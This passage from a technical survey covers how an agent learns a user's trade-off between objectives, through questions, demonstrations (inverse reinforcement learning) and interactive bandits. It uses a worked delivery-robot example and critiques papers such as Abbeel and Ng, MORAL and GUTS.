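$$O\!\left(\big(\sqrt{k}+1\big)^{d+14/3}\,\epsilon^{1/3}\right)$$

where $d\le k$ is the number of basis policies. This grows exponentially with $d$. A second version ignores directions in which no policy has much value, and reduces the bound to $O(k^{13/6}\epsilon^{1/3})$, but the designer has to set a cut-off in advance. In either version, halving the bound requires a user who can notice differences an eighth as large. The program can't buy that precision with more questions. Shao and colleagues don't know whether the cube root is unavoidable.

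The choice of policy can be more robust than the bound suggests. If the robot's owner can't notice differences of up to 0.3 points, the estimated weight could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.62. B is the best policy throughout this range, so the owner loses nothing from the error in the estimate.

The assumptions are demanding. Utility must be linear, the program must know the environment well enough to compute policies, and the user must never give a wrong answer when the difference is larger than $\epsilon$. A binary search also moves towards the point where the user is indifferent, which is where people make the most mistakes. Like other methods that assume error-free answers, it can't recover from an early mistake.

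Another difficulty is that the policy that does nothing has to score zero on every objective, but a parked robot avoids every collision and should get a high safety score. The engineer could count safe deliveries instead of avoided collisions, which would give a parked robot zero. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that finding a suitable policy takes domain knowledge.

A user also needs to understand the policies. Most people learn nothing from a list of actions for every state, and a single run may be unrepresentative. Shao and colleagues propose showing at most $k+1$ runs, each with a percentage, whose weighted average exactly equals the policy's value vector. For example, one route to the airport might take 40 minutes in 90% of cases and three hours in 10%, while the subway always takes an hour. Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that such a set exists. The program finds it efficiently by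 extending a few partial runs one step at a time. After each step, it discards all but $k+1$ of them and adjusts the percentages to keep the average the same.

Showing a small random sample of runs would be simpler, but it would probably miss rare crashes. The weighted set includes their effect on the average, but it may not show how much the runs vary, because many different sets can have the same average. That variation doesn't matter under linear utility, but failing to show it could mislead an owner who needs every delivery to meet a minimum standard.

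### When to stop

The simplest approach is to let the user decide when to stop. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (Weng, 2017) describes asking the user questions until they are satisfied with a proposed solution or only one solution is left. But a satisfied user may not know that a better solution exists, and waiting until only one is left can take too long.

A program can instead stop when the remaining loss is small enough. Chajewska and colleagues use the expected loss, and Regan and Boutilier the maximum regret. For an owner who prefers B to both D and A, the two measures fall as follows:

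| What the program knows | Choice | Expected loss | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B | 0.79 | 3 |
| Owner prefers B to D | B | 0.43 | 2 |
| Owner also prefers B to A | B | 0 | 0 |

The program would have chosen B at every stage, so the questions only confirmed the choice for this owner and didn't improve the outcome. Similarly, in Regan and Boutilier's random problems, the program had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions but took about twice as many to prove that the policy was optimal. Someone willing to do without the proof could stop much earlier, though the program can't tell in advance for which users stopping early is safe.

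Neither threshold accounts for the effort of answering. After the owner has chosen B over D, the answer to "A or B?" is worth 0.43 points on average. The program should therefore ask the question if answering takes effort equivalent to losing 0.3 points, but stop and use B if the effort is equivalent to losing 0.5 points.

Bıyık and colleagues propose a similar rule for information gain. The program subtracts a penalty for asking each question from the question's gain, and stops when no result is positive. They argue that this rule is optimal because questions have diminishing returns, meaning that a question reveals no more after other questions than it would on its own. However, their proof seems to cover only sequences of questions fixed in advance. Suppose an owner is equally likely to run a hospital or a warehouse, and answers questions about the other setting at random. A question about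 hospitals then yields half a bit at first, but a full bit after the owner says they run a hospital. If the penalty is 1.1 bits for asking which setting it is and 0.6 for every other question, the program asks nothing, even though asking about the setting and then asking one question about that setting would yield 2 bits for a total penalty of 1.7.

This problem is more obvious with value of information. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with one safe decision, worth 0.75 on average, and six risky ones. Six outcomes form a circle, and each risky decision leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability. The user loves one pair of neighbours (about 0.95 each) and dislikes the other four outcomes (about 0.05 each), but the program doesn't know which pair the user loves.

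Suppose the program asks about one outcome and learns that the user loves it. Two pairs are still possible, and the best risky decision is worth 0.95 or 0.5, depending on the pair. The average is 0.725, so the safe decision is still better. No single answer can change the choice, so each question on its own has a value of zero, and a program that looks one question ahead asks nothing. But if the answers are reliable, three questions are always enough to identify the pair and raise the utility to about 0.95. With Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, they are clearly worth asking.

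Boutilier's solution is to plan the whole conversation. The unknown utility function plays the part of a hidden state, and at each step the program either asks a question or makes its decision. If $P$ is the current distribution over utility functions and $P_r$ is the distribution after answer $r$, then the value of the situation is

$$V(P) = \max\Big\{\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{P}[u(\pi)],\;\; \max_{q}\Big[-c(q)+\gamma\sum_{r}P(r\mid q)\,V(P_r)\Big]\Big\}$$

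The program stops when the first term is at least as large as the second, so it needs no separate stopping rule. $V$ is hard to compute because there are infinitely many distributions. Boutilier approximated it before any conversation began, which took hours for small problems but let the program decide almost instantly afterwards. The approximation was rough enough that the program often got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions. For a problem like the robot's, looking two questions ahead is probably good enough and much easier.

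In this model, making a decision ends the conversation. But the robot can deliver a parcel today and ask a question tomorrow, so it doesn't have to settle everything before its first delivery. Researchers describe such situations as assistance games, in which a person and a machine both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. Asking is one of the machine's possible actions, and the machine weighs the downside of asking against the benefit for all later actions.

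Suppose answering "B or D?" reduces the owner's utility by 5 points, and the answer improves each delivery by 0.5 points on average. The question isn't worth asking for a single delivery, but after ten the gains make up for the 5 points lost. If the robot will make a thousand deliveries, it should usually ask at once, because each delivery made before the answer loses half a point on average. The exception is an owner with no settled view, who may give a better answer after watching the robot use B for a few days. Waiting makes sense only if B is safe enough to try. If the robot might do permanent damage before the owner can object, it should ask first, even when answering is a large burden on the owner.

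## Inferring the trade-off from behaviour

Answering questions takes effort, and the owner may already have shown the robot what it needs to know. If the owner has been steering the robot by remote control, the engineer has recordings of the owner making the trade-off that nobody could state. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such recordings to infer a reward that explains the behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward.

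The engineer could instead train the robot to copy the recorded actions, but recordings cover only some situations. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that nobody has a list of what a given driver would do in every situation, though datasets of real traffic are available. A robot that only copies also can't use an option the owner never had. The engineer can evaluate any new policy with an estimate of how the owner weighs the objectives.

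### What a single choice reveals

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterise all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Some of these are useless, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. The problem is smaller if the engineer knows the objectives and lacks only the weights, because weights that sum to 1 can't all be zero. A milder form remains if the engineer lists battery use as a third objective and all five policies use the same amount, because putting all the weight on battery use then makes them equally good.

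With known objectives and linear utility, a weight vector fits the observed behaviour if

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}^{\text{observed}} \ge \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}^{\pi} \quad\text{for every available policy } \pi$$

If the owner uses B, the weight on speed, $w$, can be anything from 1/3 to 5/7. Each bound comes from a separate action. In the earlier version of the problem with a busy corridor and a detour, entering the corridor shows that $w$ is at least 1/3, since an owner with a lower weight would take the detour and end up with D. At the end of the corridor, the owner picks a continuation worth (6, 6) over one worth (8, 1), which shows that $w$ is at most 5/7.

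Among the many reward functions that fit, Ng and Russell prefer one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. If we compare whole policies, the margin for B is widest at a weight of about 0.55, where B is worth 7.09 and the next best policies, A and C, are worth 5.91. This rule only breaks ties. It would give 0.5 if C weren't available, although the engineer would learn nothing about the owner from C's removal.

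How much the remaining uncertainty matters depends on what the robot can do next. Suppose a software update adds a policy F with a speed of 9 and a safety of 4. Its utility is $4+5w$, which makes it the best policy for weights from 2/3 to 3/4. The old recordings of an owner who used B before the update fit both a weight of 0.5, for which B is still best, and a weight of 0.7, for which F is better.

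In this case the ambiguity does little harm. If all weights from 1/3 to 5/7 are equally likely, B is still the best choice with probability 7/8, and an owner who would be better off with F loses at most 1/7 of a point by staying with B. Switching to F could lose a whole point. If the owner has F available and still uses B, the upper bound on the weight falls from 5/7 to 2/3.

### Matching average outcomes

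Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the ambiguity by not trying to recover the weights. Their main example is highway driving. They could both drive competently, but didn't believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the right lane or colliding with another car. If each feature is an objective, a policy's expected feature totals are its value vector.

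The robot then only has to match the demonstrator's value vector. If its average speed and safety are both within 0.1 of the owner's, its utility is also within 0.1, whatever the owner's weight. The simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms works as follows:

1. Start with any policy and subtract its value vector from the demonstrator's.
2. Use the difference as weights, and find the best policy for them.
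3. Mix the new policy with the previous ones to get closer to the demonstrator's averages.
4. Repeat until the remaining difference is small enough.

Suppose the owner demonstrates B, with averages of (8, 6), and the robot starts with E, at (4, 5). The difference is (4, 1), which gives speed a weight of 0.8, and the best policy for that weight is A. Using A in 5/13 of runs and E in the rest gives about (6.3, 3.5), the closest a mixture of the two can get to the owner's averages. The remaining difference is about (1.7, 2.5), which gives speed a weight of 0.4. The best policy for that weight is B, which matches the owner exactly.

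The owner's true weight might be 0.6 instead of 0.4, but B is the best option at both weights. Abbeel and Ng stress that their guarantee doesn't require recovering the correct reward. But the guarantee doesn't help if the options change, so an engineer who has matched B this way still doesn't know whether to switch to F.

With two objectives, their formula requires about 1,750 demonstrated runs to be 95% sure of losing no more than a tenth of the largest possible total reward. Their experiments needed far fewer. In a grid world with 64 regions, a few of which gave rewards, a handful of demonstrations brought the algorithm close to the expert's performance, while three methods that copied the expert's actions needed many more. The algorithm needed even fewer when it was told in advance which regions had rewards, which suggests that knowing the objectives helps.

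In the driving experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous. The algorithm reproduced each style, at least qualitatively. However, a person chose the final policy by inspecting the candidates, and there was no true reward to score it against.

In this experiment, one driver stayed off the road and steered back onto it to hit cars. Another kept to the middle lane and ignored the other cars. Both had the same score for collisions, 0.06, but the method gave collisions a weight of 0.108 for the first driver and only 0.009 for the second. It apparently distinguished a driver who wanted to crash from one who merely didn't mind, although Abbeel and Ng's theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

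### Demonstrators who make mistakes

An owner steering by remote control will sometimes choose badly. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this with a probabilistic model. In an environment without randomness, the probability of a run $\tau$ with return vector $\mathbf{G}(\tau)$ is

$$P(\tau\mid\mathbf{w}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{G}(\tau)\big)}{\sum_{\tau'}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{G}(\tau')\big)}$$

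With only two possible runs, this is the Bradley-Terry model, and $\beta$ is again the sensitivity. If the weights don't have to sum to 1, their size can take the place of $\beta$. The best-fitting weights make the model's average outcomes equal the demonstrator's, so the method keeps Abbeel and Ng's matching condition. Ziebart and colleagues applied it to over 100,000 miles of GPS records from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh.

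Suppose the robot's owner has a sensitivity of 1, and the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are equally likely at first.

| Weight on speed | After one run with B | After five runs with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | under 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

The last four runs make the estimate more precise only because the model assumes that the owner sometimes makes mistakes. Under that assumption, an owner with a weight of 0.8 would usually have chosen A at least once. If the owner always uses B, the estimate settles at about 0.56, even if their true weight is 0.4 and they stick to B out of habit.

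An owner who always uses C causes a worse problem, since C isn't best at any weight. C comes closest to being best at $w=1/3$, where it is worth 6.33 and both B and D are worth 6.67. A program that looks for the closest fit will return 1/3 and recommend B or D, which the owner never chose. The probabilistic model also gives a weight of about 1/3, and it predicts B and D in 34% of runs each and C in only 25%.

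More recordings of C shrink the standard error of this estimate, to only about 0.02 after 100 runs. An engineer can catch the mistake by checking the model's predictions, because the fitted model gives ten runs of C in a row a probability of less than one in a million. Changing the sensitivity doesn't help, since no positive value makes C the most likely choice.

Matching averages works better for this owner. Using B in eight runs out of 18, D in seven and E in three gives an average of (5, 7), the same as C. But if the owner chose C because every run needs a safety of at least 7, this mixture fails in 11 of the 18 runs. The engineer would then do better to copy the owner and use C.

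### Training a network to infer the weights

The methods of Abbeel and Ng and of Ziebart and colleagues have to solve a new planning problem for every guess at the weights. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, do this work in advance:

1. They train an agent that takes a weight vector as an input.
2. They run the agent with many weight vectors and record the total reward on each objective.
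3. They train a small neural network to predict the weights from the totals.
4. They give the network a demonstrator's average totals, and it returns an estimate of the weights.

The user contributes nothing before the last step, which takes less than a second. Lu and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments:

| Environment | Objectives | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 2 | Choose one of ten treasures, trading value against time |
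| Traffic | 5 | Collect two items, with the option of walking on a busy road |
| Item Gathering | 6 | Collect coloured items near a second agent that wants the red ones |

They compared it with two methods that train an agent from scratch for every guess at the weights. One is the projection method of Ikenaga and Arai (2018), which builds on Abbeel and Ng's work. The other, by Takayama and Arai (2022), raises or lowers each weight depending on how the agent's totals differ from the demonstrator's.

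In Deep Sea Treasure, researchers know which weights lead to which treasure, so an estimate is correct if it falls in the right interval. The table shows the reported accuracy over the ten treasures.

| Method | Optimal demonstrations | Demonstrations with mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 100% | 100% |
| Ikenaga and Arai | 80% | 90% |
| Takayama and Arai | 90% | 80% |

The last figure should apparently be 70%, because three of the ten listed estimates fall outside their intervals. With ten cases, one treasure changes the figure by 10 points.

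The network can score perfectly here without finding the demonstrator's weight. The interval for the second treasure runs from 0.06 to 0.07 and the one for the tenth from 0.51 to 1, and the network's estimates lie near the middle of each. For the tenth treasure it returned 0.75. One would expect this from a network trained to minimise squared error, since its best prediction is the average of all the training weights that lead to the same outcome. For an owner who uses B, it would return about 0.52. If the engineer had trained it on a different spread of weights, the estimate would differ.

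The results are more mixed with more objectives. For the most cautious style in Traffic, the network estimated a weight of 0.04 for breaking the rules instead of 0.09, but its other four estimates were within 0.03 of the true weights. In Item Gathering, the "cooperative" demonstrator had a weight of 0.30 on red items, but the network estimated 0.07 from optimal demonstrations. Its estimates for the "fair" and "generous" demonstrators were both 0.09, so it hardly distinguished the three demonstrators. These errors may matter little if the different weights lead to similar behaviour. Measured by utility, the average error in Item Gathering was 91% lower than with Ikenaga and Arai's method and 83% lower than with Takayama and Arai's.

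The two versions of the study simulate mistakes differently. In 2023, three quarters of the training examples included unnecessary steps, and the test demonstrations had one or two. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024), in a longer paper with the same main title, instead let the agent sometimes take its second- or third-best action, and made half of the demonstrations suboptimal. Accuracy in Deep Sea Treasure was still 100%. In Traffic, the error was 95% and 98% lower than those of the two competing methods, and in Item Gathering it was about 75% lower than either. The network also inferred a negative weight for a demonstrator who wanted the second agent to fail, whereas in 2023 the researchers had supplied the sign.

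The method was also faster, although the savings varied a lot between the two versions:

| Environment | Time saved, 2023 (against Ikenaga and Arai; Takayama and Arai) | Time saved, 2024 (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 77%; 71% | 95%; 88% |
| Traffic | 16%; 16% | 88%; 68% |
| Item Gathering | 31%; 29% | 82%; 50% |

The savings should be larger than these figures suggest when there are many users, because the same network works for all of them, while the older methods start again for each one.

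The 2024 paper's correctness proof relies on the theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. It therefore shows only that a suitable network exists if there is a continuous function from outcomes to weights. It doesn't show that training will find that network, or which of the many weights that lead to the same outcome the function should return.

A larger limitation is that all the demonstrators were trained agents whose mistakes resembled those in the training data. The experiments show that a network can infer a simulated agent's weights from its behaviour, but people may behave quite differently, and Lu and colleagues leave human demonstrations to future work. In 2024 they also averaged 100 demonstrations for each weight vector, more than most users would want to give.

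Averaging can hide changes in a person's preferences. Martin notes in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one person isn't always consistent. Suppose the robot's owner uses A on busy days and D on quiet ones, half the time each. A network trained to allow for mistakes might classify the average, (6, 5), as a flawed attempt at B, a policy the owner never used. Recording which places the agent visits, instead of its total rewards, might help distinguish the busy days from the quiet ones. In the 2024 tests, estimates from such records were worse in Deep Sea Treasure, better in Traffic and similar in Item Gathering.

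The method involves no questions, so the person demonstrating doesn't have to cooperate. In *Preference Inference from Demonstration in Multi-objective Multi-agent Decision Making*, Lu (2023) plans to let agents infer their opponents' preferences and gain an advantage over them. Someone with a record of a user's behaviour could use the same technique against that user.

### Unknown safety limits

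Lu and colleagues' network returns a single weight vector, with no indication of how certain it is. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a probability distribution over the weights instead. Their method is also offline, which means that it learns from stored data without trying anything in the environment. It first learns policies for many weight vectors, then looks for weights that fit a few demonstrated steps. The score of a weight vector is roughly

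$$\log P(\mathbf{w}) + \sum_i\Big[\log\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(a_i\mid s_i) - \delta\,\big\|\mathbf{Q}(s_i,a_i,\mathbf{w}) - \mathbf{r}_i - \gamma\mathbf{V}(s'_i,\mathbf{w})\big\|^2\Big]$$

The first term is the prior. The second is high if the policy for $\mathbf{w}$ would probably have taken the demonstrated actions. The last term is a penalty that grows if $\mathbf{Q}$ and $\mathbf{V}$, the value estimates for $\mathbf{w}$, predict the demonstrated rewards and next states badly. The size of this penalty is set by $\delta$. Lin and colleagues then fit a normal distribution to the weights that score well.

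They use the same approach when the demonstrator respects an unstated safety limit, treating the limited quantity as another objective and inferring its weight. If the estimate is too low, the robot may break the limit, so they use the average of the highest plausible safety weights instead of the overall average. Suppose the demonstrations suggest weights of 0.5 on both speed and safety, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for safety. Averaging the top tenth of the distribution raises the safety weight to about 1.03. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the weight on speed is 0.33, just low enough for the robot to use D. If further demonstrations reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, the weight on speed is 0.43 and the robot uses B.

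Lin and colleagues say that a problem with a safety limit is uniquely equivalent to one with a suitable weight, which seems too strong. For the owner who wants an average safety of at least 7, no weight selects only the right mixture of B and D, so the agent may return B and break the limit. Adding caution makes it return D, which meets the limit but is much slower than necessary.

In tests on simulated robots with two objectives, the method did about as well as the same learning algorithms given the true weights. It clearly beat two alternatives that adapted to the demonstrations without inferring weights. It got reasonable results from as few as 16 demonstrated steps, and more steps improved them. On the safety tasks, the better of its two versions broke few limits, while the other did badly because its training data contained many poor runs. As in Lu and colleagues' experiments, the demonstrations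 came from existing datasets of simulated behaviour rather than from people showing what they wanted. Lin and colleagues add that the method needs extra computation when the robot goes into use, and that choosing good demonstrations may take expertise.

### When a mistake looks like a preference

Every method in this section assumes that the demonstrator makes no mistakes, makes them at random, or makes mistakes like those of a trained agent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argue that every method needs some such assumption. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour, including any mistakes. Any reward function can then fit any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner.

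Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't reliably reveal what they want. The person might be perfectly rational and want what they choose, perfectly anti-rational and want the opposite, or want nothing and simply act that way. These explanations are all about as simple as any that fits the behaviour. The true account of the person's values and biases is probably more complex, so choosing the simplest explanation would tend to rule it out. Recording more behaviour doesn't help, because the result holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

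Knowing the objectives rules out some of these explanations. An owner who always did the opposite of what they wanted would never use B, because B beats E on both objectives and so is never the worst policy, whatever the weight. But this reasoning assumes that the owner values speed and safety, and the engineer didn't learn that from the recordings.

Ordinary biases are harder to exclude. Suppose late parcels are so visible that the owner, when steering, gives speed twice as much importance relative to safety as they would on reflection. If they use B, they are still acting on a weight between 1/3 and 5/7, but the weight they would endorse is between 0.2 and 0.56, so the right policy could be D. The recordings are the same whether or not the owner has this bias.

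One reply is to settle for a robot that matches the owner's averages. Such a robot does as well as the owner did, but it also repeats the owner's bias. If the weight the owner would endorse is 0.3, the robot repeats the loss of 0.3 points that the owner already incurred by using B instead of D. That may be acceptable for deliveries, but this approach does not correct the owner's mistakes, and it helps only while the robot has the same options as the owner.

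The engineer can also observe the owner in several environments. The best policy changes at different weights in a new building, so the owner's choices there add new bounds. Six buildings, each with two routes that are equally good at the midpoint of the remaining range, would narrow the range from 0.38 to 0.006 if the owner made no mistakes. This solves the problem with F, but if the owner has the same bias in every building, more observations only make the wrong estimate more precise. An owner who would endorse 0.3 but acts with the bias above would appear to have a weight of 0.46. If the bias is stronger in some buildings, the estimates will conflict, and the engineer can at least tell that something is wrong.

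The engineer could also measure the bias directly by giving the owner practice tasks with a stated goal and seeing how their choices fall short of it. This makes the assumption about mistakes more realistic, but the engineer must still assume that the owner makes the same kinds of mistakes when pursuing their own goals.

The remaining option is to ask the owner questions as well, and the robot can combine the answers with demonstrations while it is still learning. For example, the engineer could show the owner the collision figures for B and D and ask whether they still prefer B. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to answers, because answering is a kind of behaviour. If the owner says they prefer D but keeps using B, the engineer has to decide whether to trust the answer or the habit. Most people would trust an answer given calmly with the figures in view over a habit formed in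 a hurry. That assumption seems sensible, but no recording of the owner could confirm it.

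## Learning the policies and the preferences together

Optimistic linear support needed five solves to find A, B and D and prove that the set was complete. The engineer could have managed with four by asking the owner to compare D and A after the first two solves, when only those policies were known. If the owner prefers D, the weight on speed must be below 0.5, so the engineer can skip the solve at 5/7. The other two solves find B and show that nothing better exists for weights up to 0.5. The owner then only has to choose between B and D.

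One solve is a small saving, but the saving should grow with the number of objectives, because more of the possible trade-offs are irrelevant to any one user. However, the owner has to be available during training, which may take days. The results are also less useful to the next owner. If that owner cares mostly about speed, the engineer can offer A and B but hasn't checked whether a better policy lies between them.

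The case for asking early is strongest when the agent is already working while it learns. Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models*, give the example of an ambulance service that wants fast responses, low fuel costs and little stress for its drivers. The service may have to try out deployment strategies on real emergencies, so any strategy it turns out not to want will already have done some harm.

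### Interactive Thompson sampling

Roijers and colleagues study bandits, the simplest problems of this kind. An agent chooses repeatedly from the same options, called arms, and there are no states. Each arm $a$ returns a noisy reward vector with an unknown average $\boldsymbol{\mu}_a$. If $a(t)$ is the arm used at step $t$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}^*$ is the average of the arm this user would like best, the total regret after $T$ steps is

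$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(\boldsymbol{\mu}^*) - u(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{a(t)})\big]$$

The agent has to learn what rewards the arms give and what the user wants. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, deals with the first. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average reward, draws one possible value for each arm, and uses the arm with the highest draw. Arms the agent knows little about sometimes get a high draw, so the agent tries them.

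Interactive Thompson sampling also keeps a distribution over the user's weight vector. At each step, it does the following:

1. It draws a value vector for every arm and one weight vector, and finds the best arm.
2. It repeats this with fresh draws.
3. If the two draws lead to different arms, it asks the user to compare them.
4. It uses the first arm and records the reward.

Suppose the delivery robot already knows what its five policies achieve, and every weight on speed is equally likely. Two random weights lead to different policies 66% of the time, so the robot will probably ask a question at the first step. If the owner says they prefer B to D, that probability falls to 49%. If the owner also prefers B to A, every remaining weight leads to B, so the robot stops asking, whereas under information gain it would continue.

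The rule for acting seems less well suited to an unknown user. On its first delivery, the robot has a 29% chance of using A, the reckless policy, although the owner hasn't asked for it. At this stage, the robot's policies are worth 6.1 points on average, while B would be worth 7. Ordinary Thompson sampling takes such risks because trying an arm shows what the arm does. But the robot can learn the owner's weight only from answers, not from using A. A more cautious version could draw random weights to choose its questions and use the average weight to choose its actions.

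Roijers and colleagues report that, when utility is linear, the interactive method needs about as many tries as ordinary Thompson sampling with a single reward. It fails when utility is not linear. In one of their tests, the user's utility was proportional to the product of two objectives, and the best of five arms had an average of (0.4, 0.4). Two others averaged (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), so no weighted sum would select the balanced arm. The regret of interactive Thompson sampling kept growing at a steady rate.

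Their newer algorithm, Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling (GUTS), replaces the weight vector with a Gaussian process, which can represent a utility function of almost any shape. It removes dominated arms from each draw, so the user gets no questions about them. It draws the value vectors only once per step and varies only the utility function, which left regret unchanged but significantly reduced the number of questions. It also limits questions to arms whose recorded rewards differ significantly.

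On the five-arm problem, GUTS did almost as well as a version of Thompson sampling that knew the user's utility function from the start. On random problems with 20 arms and two objectives, its regret after 1,500 tries was only 5.8% higher than that of the fully informed version. A user who has other work to do can't answer a question at every step, so Roijers and colleagues also tested a minimum wait between questions:

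| Minimum wait (tries) | Extra regret after 500 tries | Questions, compared with no wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.6% | 78.9% |
| 10 | 25.3% | 64.1% |
| 20 | 38.8% | 45.4% |

With a wait of 20, the user gets at most 23 questions in 500 tries, which seems reasonable for a service that runs for months. The gap to the informed version grew with four and six objectives. Errors in the user's judgement made little difference at 2% or 10% of the best arm's utility, but at 20%, a run of wrong answers sometimes sent GUTS to a worse arm for a long time. All the users were simulated. The measure of regret applies utility to averages (SER), so it doesn't fit an ambulance service that needs every response to be fast enough.

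Asking at fixed intervals is also a crude way to ration questions. *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent one budget for trying arms and another for asking questions, and lets it plan ahead to decide when to ask. The agent found the best arm significantly more often this way than by asking at fixed intervals.

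### Objectives learned from several experts

A bandit agent at least observes a reward for each objective. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, start with demonstrations by several experts who may disagree about what matters. Their method has two stages. In the first, inverse reinforcement learning produces one reward model per expert, and these models become the objectives. The designer can add a hand-written reward for the main task. The second stage finds the weights:

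1. The program starts with a uniform distribution over weight vectors.
2. It trains the agent for a while on the weighted sum of the rewards, using the average weights.
3. It shows the user two of the agent's recent runs and asks which is better.
4. It updates the distribution with the Bradley-Terry model and returns to step 2.

The program therefore trains one policy and adjusts its target as answers come in, rather than building a coverage set. Large rewards could make a single answer rule out too many weights, so the program first divides each reward model by the return of a policy trained to imitate the corresponding expert.

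In the first experiment, an agent moves around a small grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The hand-written reward counts only time spent at the extinguisher. The program learned the value of rescuing people from 50 demonstrations, then asked 25 questions. The simulated user always preferred the run with more rescues and used firefighting only to break ties. Peschl and colleagues compared MORAL with the method of Paul Christiano and colleagues, which learns a single reward from comparisons alone:

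| | MORAL | Single learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| People rescued (of 6) | 5.76 | 5.62 |
| Firefighting score | 40.1 | 12.3 |
| Questions | 25 | 1,000 |

Ten questions were enough for MORAL to rescue everyone consistently, though this left less time to fight the fire. The difference in the number of questions exaggerates MORAL's advantage, because the other method had neither the demonstrations nor the firefighting reward. The comparison shows that a program needs fewer questions when it already has the objectives and only has to find the balance between them.

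The second experiment used a larger grid, where an agent could deliver packages, help people or clean tiles, and could break vases by stepping on them. One simulated expert helped people and the other cleaned, and both avoided the vases. Each simulated user wanted the three activities in certain proportions, such as 3:1:1. After 25 questions, most of the trained agents came close to those proportions.

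These users are odd, however, because they care only about proportions. A user who wants equal shares would prefer a run with one delivery, one person helped and one tile cleaned to a run with six, five and five. The test shows that MORAL can reach a requested mix even when the answers don't come from a weighted sum, but it is weaker evidence of how well MORAL serves users who want as much as possible of everything.

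MORAL picks its questions by volume removal, the rule that can give its highest score to a choice between two identical options. It still did better with this rule than with random questions, perhaps because it only chooses from random pairs of recent runs, which are rarely identical. Mistakes by the user did more damage, and when 10% of the answers were random, the agent's mix was much further from the requested one. Even with 30% random answers, though, MORAL was slightly more accurate than a version that asked random questions and got perfect answers.

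The experts' shared habits also limit what the user can change. In a further test without the delivery reward, the simulated user always preferred the run that broke more vases, but the agent still learned to break fewer. Peschl and colleagues present this as protection against malicious users, which it is if the experts agree on something good. But the user's answers can only change how much each expert counts, so a robot's owner with a sound reason to depart from the experts' shared habits would also be overruled.

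MORAL's reward models stay fixed once training on the weights begins. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested their own implementation of MORAL on simulated robots. On a hopping robot, MORAL's results peaked halfway through training and then declined steadily, despite a budget of 5,000 questions. They suspect that the agent had begun to behave in ways unlike anything in the demonstrations, where the learned rewards are unreliable. The agent's own runs might be a better source of questions about the objectives.

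### Asking what the objectives are

In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) learn the objectives from comparisons alone. A teacher sees two short runs and a weight vector, and says which run is better under those weights. The program fits a reward model with one output per objective to these answers, using the Bradley-Terry model with the weighted sum of the predicted rewards as each run's utility. Envelope Q-learning then trains a network that takes the weights as an input. The teacher keeps comparing runs as the agent improves, and the program recalculates the rewards of all stored steps after each update.

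Some of these questions are easy. If all the weight is on speed, the robot's owner only has to say which run is faster. Mu and colleagues prove that a perfect teacher who answers such single-objective questions about every pair of policies reveals the whole Pareto front. The answers show directly whether one policy beats another on every objective, so they reveal even policies like C, which no weighted sum selects.

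Other questions are much harder. To say which run is better when speed has a weight of 0.4, the owner has to know the units, add up the speed and safety of each run, and combine the totals. Someone who could do that reliably could probably have written the reward function. The answer also contains no information about the owner's own trade-off, because the 0.4 came from the program. After training, somebody still has to give the network a weight vector, so the method learns what speed and safety are but relies on the user to supply the weights that elicitation is supposed to find.

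In the experiments, a script acted as the teacher and calculated every answer from the true rewards. Each round of questions covered 300 pairs of runs under ten weight vectors, so the script gave 3,000 answers at a time, which no person could do. Mu and colleagues compared the results with envelope Q-learning trained directly on the true rewards. Expected utility was about the same for both methods in Deep Sea Treasure and in a task with six nutrients. Learning from the script's answers gave higher expected utility than training on the true rewards in an energy-storage task and in simulated motorway driving. In a resource-gathering task, its expected utility approached the best achievable, but its hypervolume was less good.

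Mu and colleagues attribute these last two results to the flexibility of preferences. That can't be the whole explanation, because the script's answers contained only information already in the true rewards. The learned rewards may have been easier to train on. In the driving task, the agent with the true rewards improved, collapsed and was still slowly recovering when the experiment stopped after 200,000 steps, so its final performance may have been temporarily low.

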